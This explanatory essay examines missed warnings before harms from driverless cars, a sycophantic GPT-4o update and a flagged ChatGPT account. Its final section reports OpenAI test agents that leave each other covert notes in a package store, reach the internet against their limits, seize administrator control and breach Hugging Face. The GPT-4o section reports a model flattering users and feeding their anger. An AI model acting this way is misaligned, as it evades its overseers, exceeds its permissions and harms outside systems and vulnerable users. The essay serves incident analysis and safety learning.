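A driverless car records almost everything its sensors detect, whereas a hospital may keep no record of what an AI tool got wrong. The car's developer should therefore be able to find dangerous errors early, and needs to, because fatal crashes are too rare to show quickly whether a car is safe.

In 2023 about 1.26 people died for every 100 million miles driven on US roads, or one for every 79 million miles. Suppose a driverless fleet is exactly as dangerous. If deaths happen independently at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). An analyst can be 95% confident that a fleet does better than people once it has driven so far without a death that a fleet at the human rate would have had only a 5% chance of doing the same:

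e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.

Under the statistical rule of three, after n miles without an event, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Showing with that confidence that the rate is below 1.26 per 100 million miles therefore takes about 240 million miles without an event.

A fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of passing this test by covering 240 million miles without a death. A single death would raise the required distance to about 376 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would average three deaths over 240 million miles.

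Smaller events are much quicker to measure. In an email quoted by Fortune (2018), a manager at Uber complained that its test cars were "hitting things every 15,000 miles". By the rule of three, only 45,000 miles without a collision would be needed to show an improvement. But measuring smaller events helps to prevent deaths only if they share causes with the fatal ones.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On 13 March 2018, Robbie Miller, a manager in the group that ran Uber's self-driving tests, emailed the head of the self-driving unit and six other executives and lawyers. He warned them that the software was dangerous and the backup drivers were poorly trained, according to The Information, which made the email public that December.

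Miller wrote that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day in February" (Corbett, 2018, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*). One car had swerved onto a pavement in Pittsburgh and kept driving, an incident he said the company "essentially ignored" for days (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2018, *Self-driving Uber swerved onto Pittsburgh sidewalk just days before fatal crash*). He also complained that Uber did not properly investigate near misses.

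Five days after the email, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although it trained its human operators to watch for them.

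The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held off braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in case of a false alarm. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start braking or steering.

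The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but considered it a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people supervising a machine stop watching it closely. Complacency gets worse as the machine gets more reliable, so a long run without trouble can make operators less attentive. Five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. Its self-driving unit had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB blamed an "inadequate safety culture" for the poor oversight of operators.

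Uber could have detected the most relevant precursor, operator distraction, with the cameras that filmed operators in its cars, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Company policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a car, but Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of the Tempe operator, who was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on the final trip. If earlier trips were similar, watching a few minutes of video would have revealed the problem.

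Uber's collision records would have been less useful. They list 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over about 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. Being hit from behind has little in common with failing to recognise a pedestrian, which supports Hale's argument for a separate triangle for each type of accident. The total is hard to reconcile with Miller's email, since damage every other day would mean about 14 cases in February alone. Miller may have included damage that occurred while a person was driving, or the records may have left out minor knocks.

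Uber could not have retrained its operators in the five days between the email and the crash, but it could have paused the tests, as it did the day after. A spokesperson later told Corbett that the team was focused on returning to the road safely, and Uber considered Miller's concerns in a safety review after the crash.

When Uber resumed tests in December 2018, each car had two people and a camera that alerted both the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and any employee could ask for testing to stop. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, newer software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the pedestrian. The NTSB also criticised Arizona, which had no process for checking a developer's safety plans before testing began and had still not created one by late 2019.

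### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM). The car hit her and stopped, then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to move the car out of traffic after one.

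Cruise (2024) published the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report on how the company responded to the crash. An engineer worked out what had happened from the car's data and told colleagues at 3:45 the next morning, about six hours after the crash. Senior leaders discussed the dragging before 7 a.m. Notes from a meeting to prepare for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, record a company lawyer's view that the dragging was the "biggest issue".

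Cruise then briefed NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) without mentioning the dragging. The staff had planned to play a 45-second video that showed it, let the video "speak for itself", and answer any questions. A poor internet connection probably kept both regulators from seeing the whole video clearly, but the staff still did not describe the dragging. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw the video clearly that afternoon and asked about the dragging. NHTSA received a copy within hours, but the DMV waited ten days for one.

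Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA, although the rules require details of what happens after a crash. Cruise had made a paralegal mainly responsible for these reports, and he did not know about the dragging when he wrote the first. In the second, a week later, Cruise reported no updates. It also kept telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the pedestrian, hours after its leaders knew otherwise.

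Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Executives had been preoccupied with correcting early news stories that blamed the Cruise car for the first collision. The law firm did not find that anyone had set out to mislead regulators, though there was some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV failed to notice the dragging.

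The firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's.

Cruise's decision to keep its cars on the road has had less attention than its briefings, but is better evidence of how it handled danger. On 3 October engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the cars' overall record did not justify grounding them. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", an extremely rare event.

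Cruise said its cars had not injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving before the crash. By the rule of three, that record rules out only rates above about one injury per 1.7 million miles. It was also largely irrelevant, because although the situation that set off the error was rare, the car might have responded just as badly the next time someone lay in front of it after a collision. Vogt dismissed the crash because it was unusual, whereas NASA's managers had dismissed foam strikes because they were familiar.

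The cars kept running for three weeks. The DMV then learned of the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 vehicles to correct the software. It publicly accepted the lawyers' conclusions and announced that it had created the post of chief safety officer. Vogt had already left, and nine other staff had left in December. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and the following month GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

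### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in the United States must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, because children may be crossing. Robotaxis run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, repeatedly failed to stop. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January 2026 the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 cases that school year, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. In Austin, cameras on the buses recorded the violations.

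NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the incident an "edge case", as Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. By early December, Texas officials had documented at least 19 more such incidents.

The bus cameras mattered because a car's own records are a poor guide to what its software missed. If the software does not identify an extended stop sign, its log may show only an ordinary manoeuvre around a parked vehicle. Waymo could still have found the error by having people, or a different program, review the footage. Without the bus cameras, the violations might have left no record outside the company.

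Waymo finished updating its software on 17 November 2025. Three days later, a lawyer for the Austin school district wrote that five incidents had occurred that month after updates meant to fix the problem. The lawyer also described a Waymo passing a bus while a student was still in the road, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools at the start and end of the school day until it could ensure its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. In December it filed a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles, but the recall covered software it had already updated.

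The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. It has no power to enforce safety rules, but companies usually adopt its recommendations. Its preliminary findings on one Austin case, reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), show why better driving software might not be enough. On 12 January a Waymo stopped for a bus, and its system prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop signs. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

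Waymo maintained that its cars behaved better around school buses than human drivers did. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*) that the cars handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week and that none of the violations had involved a collision. He added that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 violations a year. This is useful context, but a fair comparison would require knowing how often Waymos and human drivers each met a stopped bus. The absence of collisions is also weaker evidence of safety when a child was in the road.

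In November 2026 NHTSA replaced its investigation of Waymo school bus incidents with a recall query, which examines whether a fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at 2,895. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), NHTSA had found that most of the incidents it identified happened after the software update. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March.

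This shows that the update did not solve the problem. It does not prove that the update made the cars worse, or even that it failed to help, because the number of violations also depends on how many months passed, how many cars were running and how closely people were watching.

Waymo could have tested the update quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that its cars had illegally passed one in every 2,000 stopped buses. By the rule of three, 6,000 encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. At thousands of encounters a week, that might take only a few weeks. Confirming that there were no violations is harder, because it requires a check that does not depend on the software under test.

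### Construction zones and California's freeway ban

Waymo's trouble with closed roads followed a similar course. In April 2024, six of its cars got stuck near a San Francisco freeway entrance after one pulled into an area blocked off by cones and others followed, along with some human drivers. A passer-by's video appeared on Reddit. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) reported that Waymo cleared the lanes within half an hour. At the time, its cars used freeways in the area only with a human driver.

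Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025. At the launch, one of its engineers acknowledged that construction and police activity could be different on freeways and that crashes would be more severe. In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California. In one case, police chased a Waymo carrying a couple through a construction zone. One of the passengers told CBS News that he had thought they would die (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

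Waymo paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. The recall report described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed work zones, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). Freeway driving resumed in July.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and a video of it spread online. California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering work zones even after Waymo's earlier fixes. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

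Waymo also suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets but kept operating on surface streets, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. The company said the construction-zone events had involved no injuries or collisions and called them "largely isolated incidents". That description is hard to accept given the dozen or more cases in its own recall report.

### What Waymo's crash statistics leave out

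Waymo's overall safety record may nevertheless be very good. The company claims 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers and 95% fewer serious crashes. Because injuries are more common than deaths, the injury comparison becomes informative much sooner than a comparison of deaths would. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found from federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although the number of accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

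Waymo calculated the 82% figure from more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Fortune reported that November. That is just over the 240 million miles the rule of three would require with no deaths, but well short of the 376 million required after one death. An analyst would also have to decide whether to count deaths caused by another driver hitting a Waymo, and whether the human death rate for all US roads is a fair comparison for a taxi service in selected cities.

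A crash statistic also omits every violation that ends without a crash. When a Waymo passes a school bus while a child is crossing, it adds miles but no crash, which slightly improves the crash rate. An average can hide a particular weakness, since most of the miles provide little evidence of how the cars handle closed freeway lanes. Waymo's cars could be much safer than human drivers overall and still need to stay off freeways until they can recognise construction zones.

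Comparisons with human drivers also depend on the point at which they start. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who ran into the road near her school, leaving her with minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6, and that its model suggested an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. This is good evidence that the car braked quickly, but the model assumes that the human would have been driving at the same initial speed. A careful driver might have gone more slowly past a double-parked car with children and a crossing guard nearby. For that reason, NHTSA is investigating how Waymo's cars behave around schools.

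### Who saw the danger first

| Case | Who recorded or reported the danger | First major action | Injury before action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Its own test manager | Uber stopped road tests the day after the crash | One death |
| Cruise, 2023 | Its own engineers, after the crash | The DMV suspended its permit 22 days later | One serious injury |
| Waymo and school buses | School districts | Waymo updated its software in November 2025 | None reported |
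| Waymo and construction zones | Passengers and other road users, as well as Waymo | Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 | None reported |

Waymo had the best timing of the three companies, changing its software and pausing freeway rides before anyone was reported hurt in these situations. It was helped by luck and by people outside the company who had video and a reason to complain. At Uber and Cruise, employees identified serious problems but lacked the authority to stop the cars. Miller wrote to seven senior people at Uber, and Cruise's engineers raised grounding the fleet directly with the chief executive, so fear of speaking up does not explain either case.

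Outsiders' cameras have limits too, because they record only the places where someone has installed them, and dramatic events get more attention on social media. NHTSA's 2023 investigation of Cruise covered four incidents involving pedestrians, two of which it knew about only from social media. People would be less likely to film or share a less noticeable error, such as a car braking slightly too late at a crosswalk.

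Developers could seek this evidence before a problem becomes public. In December 2025 Waymo met Austin's school district to discuss collecting data on the buses' lights in different conditions, but by then the district had been recording violations for months. With a similar arrangement before the school year, Waymo could have tested its software on Austin's buses and compared its cars' logs with the district's video from the first day of term.

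## ChatGPT: an update that felt wrong and an account that was flagged

Usually only the user and the company can see a conversation with a chatbot, so OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, tends to receive warnings about it long before anyone else. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers felt that a new version of the chatbot was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. In June, staff discussed telling the police about a user's violent messages, but the company closed the account without doing so. In February 2026, that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada.

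### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update went wrong. During training, the model writes responses, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, such as whether they are correct or safe, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent information.

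Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The updated model was sycophantic, trying to please users even by feeding their anger or encouraging them to act on impulse. The failure resembles those Perrow described, in that several harmless-looking parts combined in a way that nobody foresaw.

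OpenAI ran its usual checks before the launch. Offline evaluations, which test the model on standard sets of questions, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance and related problems, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

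Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly named sycophancy as the problem. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users, and those who tried it seemed to like it.

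OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few testers' impressions, and it chose to launch. The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

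### Why the numbers outranked the testers

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching flattery because it relied on measures that flattery can improve, such as thumbs-up clicks, users' preferences between two answers, and how much they used the product. OpenAI had just trained the model partly on thumbs-up clicks, so a model that had learned to win approval too easily would also do well in the test. The test therefore shared a weakness with the training it was meant to check, much as the two safeguards at Davis-Besse had in 1977.

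The testers were the more independent check, but they had no numbers to set against the favourable ones, and no rule gave their unease any weight. Thiokol's engineers were in a similar position the night before Challenger's launch, with far more at stake.

In OpenAI's defence, testers may often feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. The company has not published how often this happens, so suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault, and that testers sense something wrong with 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. The chance that an update they dislike is faulty is then

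(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25%.

This is far from proof, but it would have justified delaying the update for a few days so that staff could ask the testers what felt wrong and write a test for it.

OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call" and changed its rules. It committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, based on staff impressions if necessary, even when A/B test results are good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

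The programmer Simon Willison had found OpenAI's first account short on detail. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's second account, Willison (2025) compared that account to a good post-mortem of a service outage. Software companies often make these reviews blameless, which means they look for causes in the system rather than a culprit. OpenAI's second account does this by naming no individual and explaining a bad decision by the evidence that made it look reasonable. The real test of the new rule will come when testers dislike an update that users love and the company wants to release.

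### Did the update hurt anyone?

Some of the replies could have been dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case, first reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* discusses the update in light of a later New York Times article about people sent "spiraling" by their conversations with a chatbot.

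Lawsuits allege much worse harm. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that by early September 2026, people had filed more than 30 suits in the United States against OpenAI and other AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harm involving chatbot users, in addition to 30 new suits about Tumbler Ridge. Most concern ChatGPT. One of the first came in August 2025 from the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

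These suits are weak evidence about the April update, because it was fully in use for only a few days and the Raine family's complaint covers months. The suits do suggest that a chatbot's manner towards a vulnerable person can be a safety matter, which OpenAI's launch tests had largely treated as a question of taste. Nobody appears to know whether the update harmed any of the people who used it that weekend, so it is unclear whether it was a near miss or an incident.

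### The account flagged in June 2025

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old woman killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school, injured about two dozen other people, and killed herself.

Eight months earlier, she had described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account and passed it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, a summary of the Wall Street Journal's original report. Mother Jones (2026) reports that company leaders decided the case did not meet the threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI banned the account but told nobody outside the company.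 It later confirmed the sequence of events.

The user opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it found this account only after police released her name.

What staff recommended is still in dispute. The plaintiffs say two employees who reviewed the account considered the threat credible and wanted to contact the police, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). An earlier claim in a Canadian court put the number at around 12. The Journal's report supports the claim that a dozen people discussed the matter, but not that all of them wanted to call the police.

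The plaintiffs also allege that Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's public relations and policy work, or someone under him, overruled the safety team. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Bond that Lehane had no part in the decision and that public relations did not influence it. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. On 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California ordered the release of the chat logs with limited redactions, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Readers of the logs should be able to see how alarming the messages were, but not what each employee thought of them.

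In either side's version of events, the warning got through the first four steps. An automated system detected it, reviewers recognised it, and it reached people with the authority to call the police. OpenAI also acted by closing the account, which enforced its rules but did nothing about the danger to people in Tumbler Ridge.

### Why a company cannot report every flag

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users, of whom 120 are planning violence. A detector catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of everybody else. It would flag about 119 planners and

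1,200,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 120,000

other people. Only about one flag in 1,000 would be right. The detector is very accurate by ordinary standards, but planners are so rare that its few mistakes about other people swamp its successes. Catching the last 1% of planners would hardly change this. Cutting the rate of wrong flags tenfold would, and even then only about one flag in 100 would be right.

Human review helps much more. A reviewer can often tell a novelist from someone making a plan, or see that an angry message was a single outburst. Suppose reviewers dismiss 99% of the false alarms and keep 90% of the real cases.

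| Stage | Planning violence | Not planning violence | Share planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 120 | 1.2 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| Flagged by the detector | 119 | 120,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Kept after human review | 107 | 1,200 | About 1 in 12 |

At 15 minutes a case, this would take about 30,000 hours, or a year's work for about 17 people. A large company can easily afford that. But the reviewers would also wrongly dismiss 12 planners, compared with the one the detector missed. Some cases would also take far longer than 15 minutes. British Columbia's government, which is also suing OpenAI, says the sealed record of the Tumbler Ridge account runs to more than 29,000 messages. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 80 hours to read them.

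The greater harm is to privacy, because strangers would read the conversations of 120,000 people who were planning nothing. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes limits on what its reviewers can see and duties of confidentiality, which reduce the intrusion but don't remove it. Police visits can also do harm. OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that an unannounced visit could distress a young person, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by Edelson PC, the law firm that represents many of the plaintiffs. Users who expect to be reported to the police may also stop confiding in the chatbot, and then nobody would see the warning signs.

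For such reasons the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?* (2026) calls automatic reporting of violent conversations "more complicated than it sounds". The arithmetic supports that view, but it is a much weaker defence of what OpenAI did in June 2025, because human reviewers had already examined the account. The case had worried trained staff enough to discuss calling the police, so OpenAI's leaders were considering something nearer the bottom row of the table than one of 120,000 raw flags.

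### The word "imminent"

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" when it banned the account. This may well have been true. In June the attack was still eight months away, so even someone who knew it was coming might not have called it imminent. A threshold like this suits an emergency call, but it will tend to screen out early warnings, which leave the most time to act.

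OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. Reviewers now accept that someone may be dangerous without having mentioned a target, a means and a time, and mental health and behavioural experts help with hard cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police. She also promised a direct contact with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of how sensitive the automated system should be. According to the letter, OpenAI had begun revising the criteria several months earlier. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect but got no answer, so it is unclear whether the company could have applied them to the account before the shooting.

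The law left the choice to OpenAI. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic for technology policy, points out that Parliament had never set out what an AI company must do when its systems detect dangerous behaviour. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* reports that OpenAI's privacy policy already allowed it to give users' data to the authorities to protect the public. In court, OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn anyone because neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. Its lawyers add that none of the more than 10,000 messages they counted mentioned the school. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had nevertheless apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police.

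It is uncertain whether a call would have prevented the shooting. British Columbia claims in its lawsuit that one call could have, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. Barrientos reports in *Did OpenAI Staff Know About Mass Shooter's Plans?* that the police had previously seized firearms from the shooter because of concerns about her mental health. A call might have helped because the police could have considered the messages alongside this history, which OpenAI's reviewers could not see, and the two together might have looked much worse than either alone. But it might not have been enough, since the police already knew she might be dangerous and she still obtained a gun.

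### How much evidence is enough?

The testers' unease about GPT-4o was a much weaker signal than a dozen people debating a call to the police. It still deserved action, because the right threshold also depends on what a false alarm costs. If p is the probability that the danger is real, C the cost of acting and L the loss that acting would prevent if the danger is real, then acting is worthwhile when

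p × L > C, or p > C/L.

For the update, C was a delay of a few days in updating a product that already worked. At the 25% probability in the earlier example, holding the launch makes sense if a bad release would do more than four times as much harm as the delay. It probably would have, because hundreds of millions of people were about to receive the update.

For the flagged user, L was enormous, but C fell on someone who might have been innocent. In the table, the police would receive about 12 referrals for every real planner. If they stopped one planner in ten, they would have to investigate about 120 people to prevent one attack. Many people would accept that to save eight lives, particularly if most of the checks were quiet conversations rather than visits by armed officers. The formula can't settle the matter, though, because it adds up harms without accounting for who bears them. People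 have a claim not to be investigated for something they wrote in private, but no comparable right to receive a chatbot update on a particular day.

OpenAI could replace these invented figures with real ones. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Solomon asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year for possible referral to the police. Such a review would show how many more people OpenAI would refer to the police under the new criteria. If the police then told OpenAI which referrals had been justified, its reviewers could learn from their false alarms as well as from the one case that ended in a massacre.

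## OpenAI and Hugging Face: the warnings of May to July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble on three earlier occasions, the first 46 days before the break-in. The danger came from the company's own tests, which it was free to stop, whereas with the ChatGPT account it had to weigh a user's privacy against an uncertain danger.

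Most of what the public knows about these warnings comes from OpenAI. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and mentioned no earlier alerts. Two weeks later, the company described the May activity at Black Hat, a security conference, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report with a timeline.

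### What staff saw and decided

OpenAI meant to keep most of the agents apart from one another, and many of them off the internet. The agents could still install software from Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's network, and in May some of them began leaving each other notes there. The first note, on 12 May, asked for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had also used Artifactory to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using Artifactory for messages, and some cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not named the team or said whom the team told.

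On 27 June a security tool detected something scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can find and exploit security flaws. They also saw the agents using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory the day before, but nobody discovered this until July.

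Late on 4 July, the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it crashed. The next day, responders investigating the outage found the administrator-level compromise. They took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw the agents had used and brought a rebuilt version online. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI's agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July. They breached Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf gave the same dates. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI's staff then traced a 19 July security alert to their own agents. On 20 July they connected their investigation with Hugging Face's, partly because both companies had found the same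 stolen credentials.

| Warning | What staff knew | What they did | Days before 11 July | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent was using the message board, and agents had reached the internet | No action that OpenAI has described | 46 | Reporting or escalation |
| 27 June | Agents in a hacking test were scanning the network and exchanging messages | Let the test continue | 14 | Recognition |
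| 5 July | Agents had administrator control of Artifactory | Repaired Artifactory and resumed tests two days later | 6 | Action, which dealt with only part of the danger |

OpenAI seems to have missed an even earlier sign altogether. An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts by 13 May, 59 days before the breach, and used them to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. Other researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were probing for a way in, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. They found no sign that the attempt succeeded. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event and had privately told Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller found. Its August report mentions an agent using somebody's exposed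 Hugging Face credential that day, but not the probing.

### Why the tests continued

The team that noticed the activity in May must have seen that something was wrong, since the agents were not supposed to have internet access. Yet the leaders who handled the July compromise did not know about the message board or understand why the messages mattered. Either the team did not report what it saw, or it told somebody who took the matter no further. As far as anyone at OpenAI knew at the time, the internet access had done no damage, so it was a near miss as well as an incident.

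The decision of 27 June is harder to understand, because the responders had most of the important facts. Agents that were supposed to work alone were sharing information and moving through the network. OpenAI has not explained why the on-call staff thought the test could continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning.

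The responders may not have found hacking strange in a hacking test. Tracing the scanning to ExploitGym gave them an innocent explanation, but it explained only where the scanning came from. The agents were supposed to attack the targets in their test, which did not include OpenAI's own network. NASA's staff made a similar mistake when they called a foam strike "in-family" because it resembled earlier ones. Near-miss bias may also have contributed, since the agents' behaviour had not yet caused harm, but nothing OpenAI has published confirms this.

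It is also unclear whether the on-call staff could have stopped the test themselves. OpenAI writes that the staff "advised" on the matter, which suggests that someone else had the authority to decide. The company has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a test.

The July warning got furthest. Responders saw the compromise, understood that it was serious, and took Artifactory down the same day. But they treated it mainly as a software vulnerability and repaired the software. The rebuild erased the message board only as a side effect. Similarly, after the 1977 event at Davis-Besse, the plant's owner fitted a new relay, which did nothing about the water level that had misled the crew. OpenAI then put the same kind of agents back on the same kind of test, with access to the same package store.

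The responders of 27 June knew about the message board, but eight days later the leaders in charge did not. Several groups judged the warnings separately, which by the first section's arithmetic should have improved the odds that one of them would act, but that arithmetic assumed each warning was enough to act on by itself. The danger was much clearer from the three warnings together, but apparently nobody was able to combine them.

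### Could OpenAI have prevented the breach?

OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. In a companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

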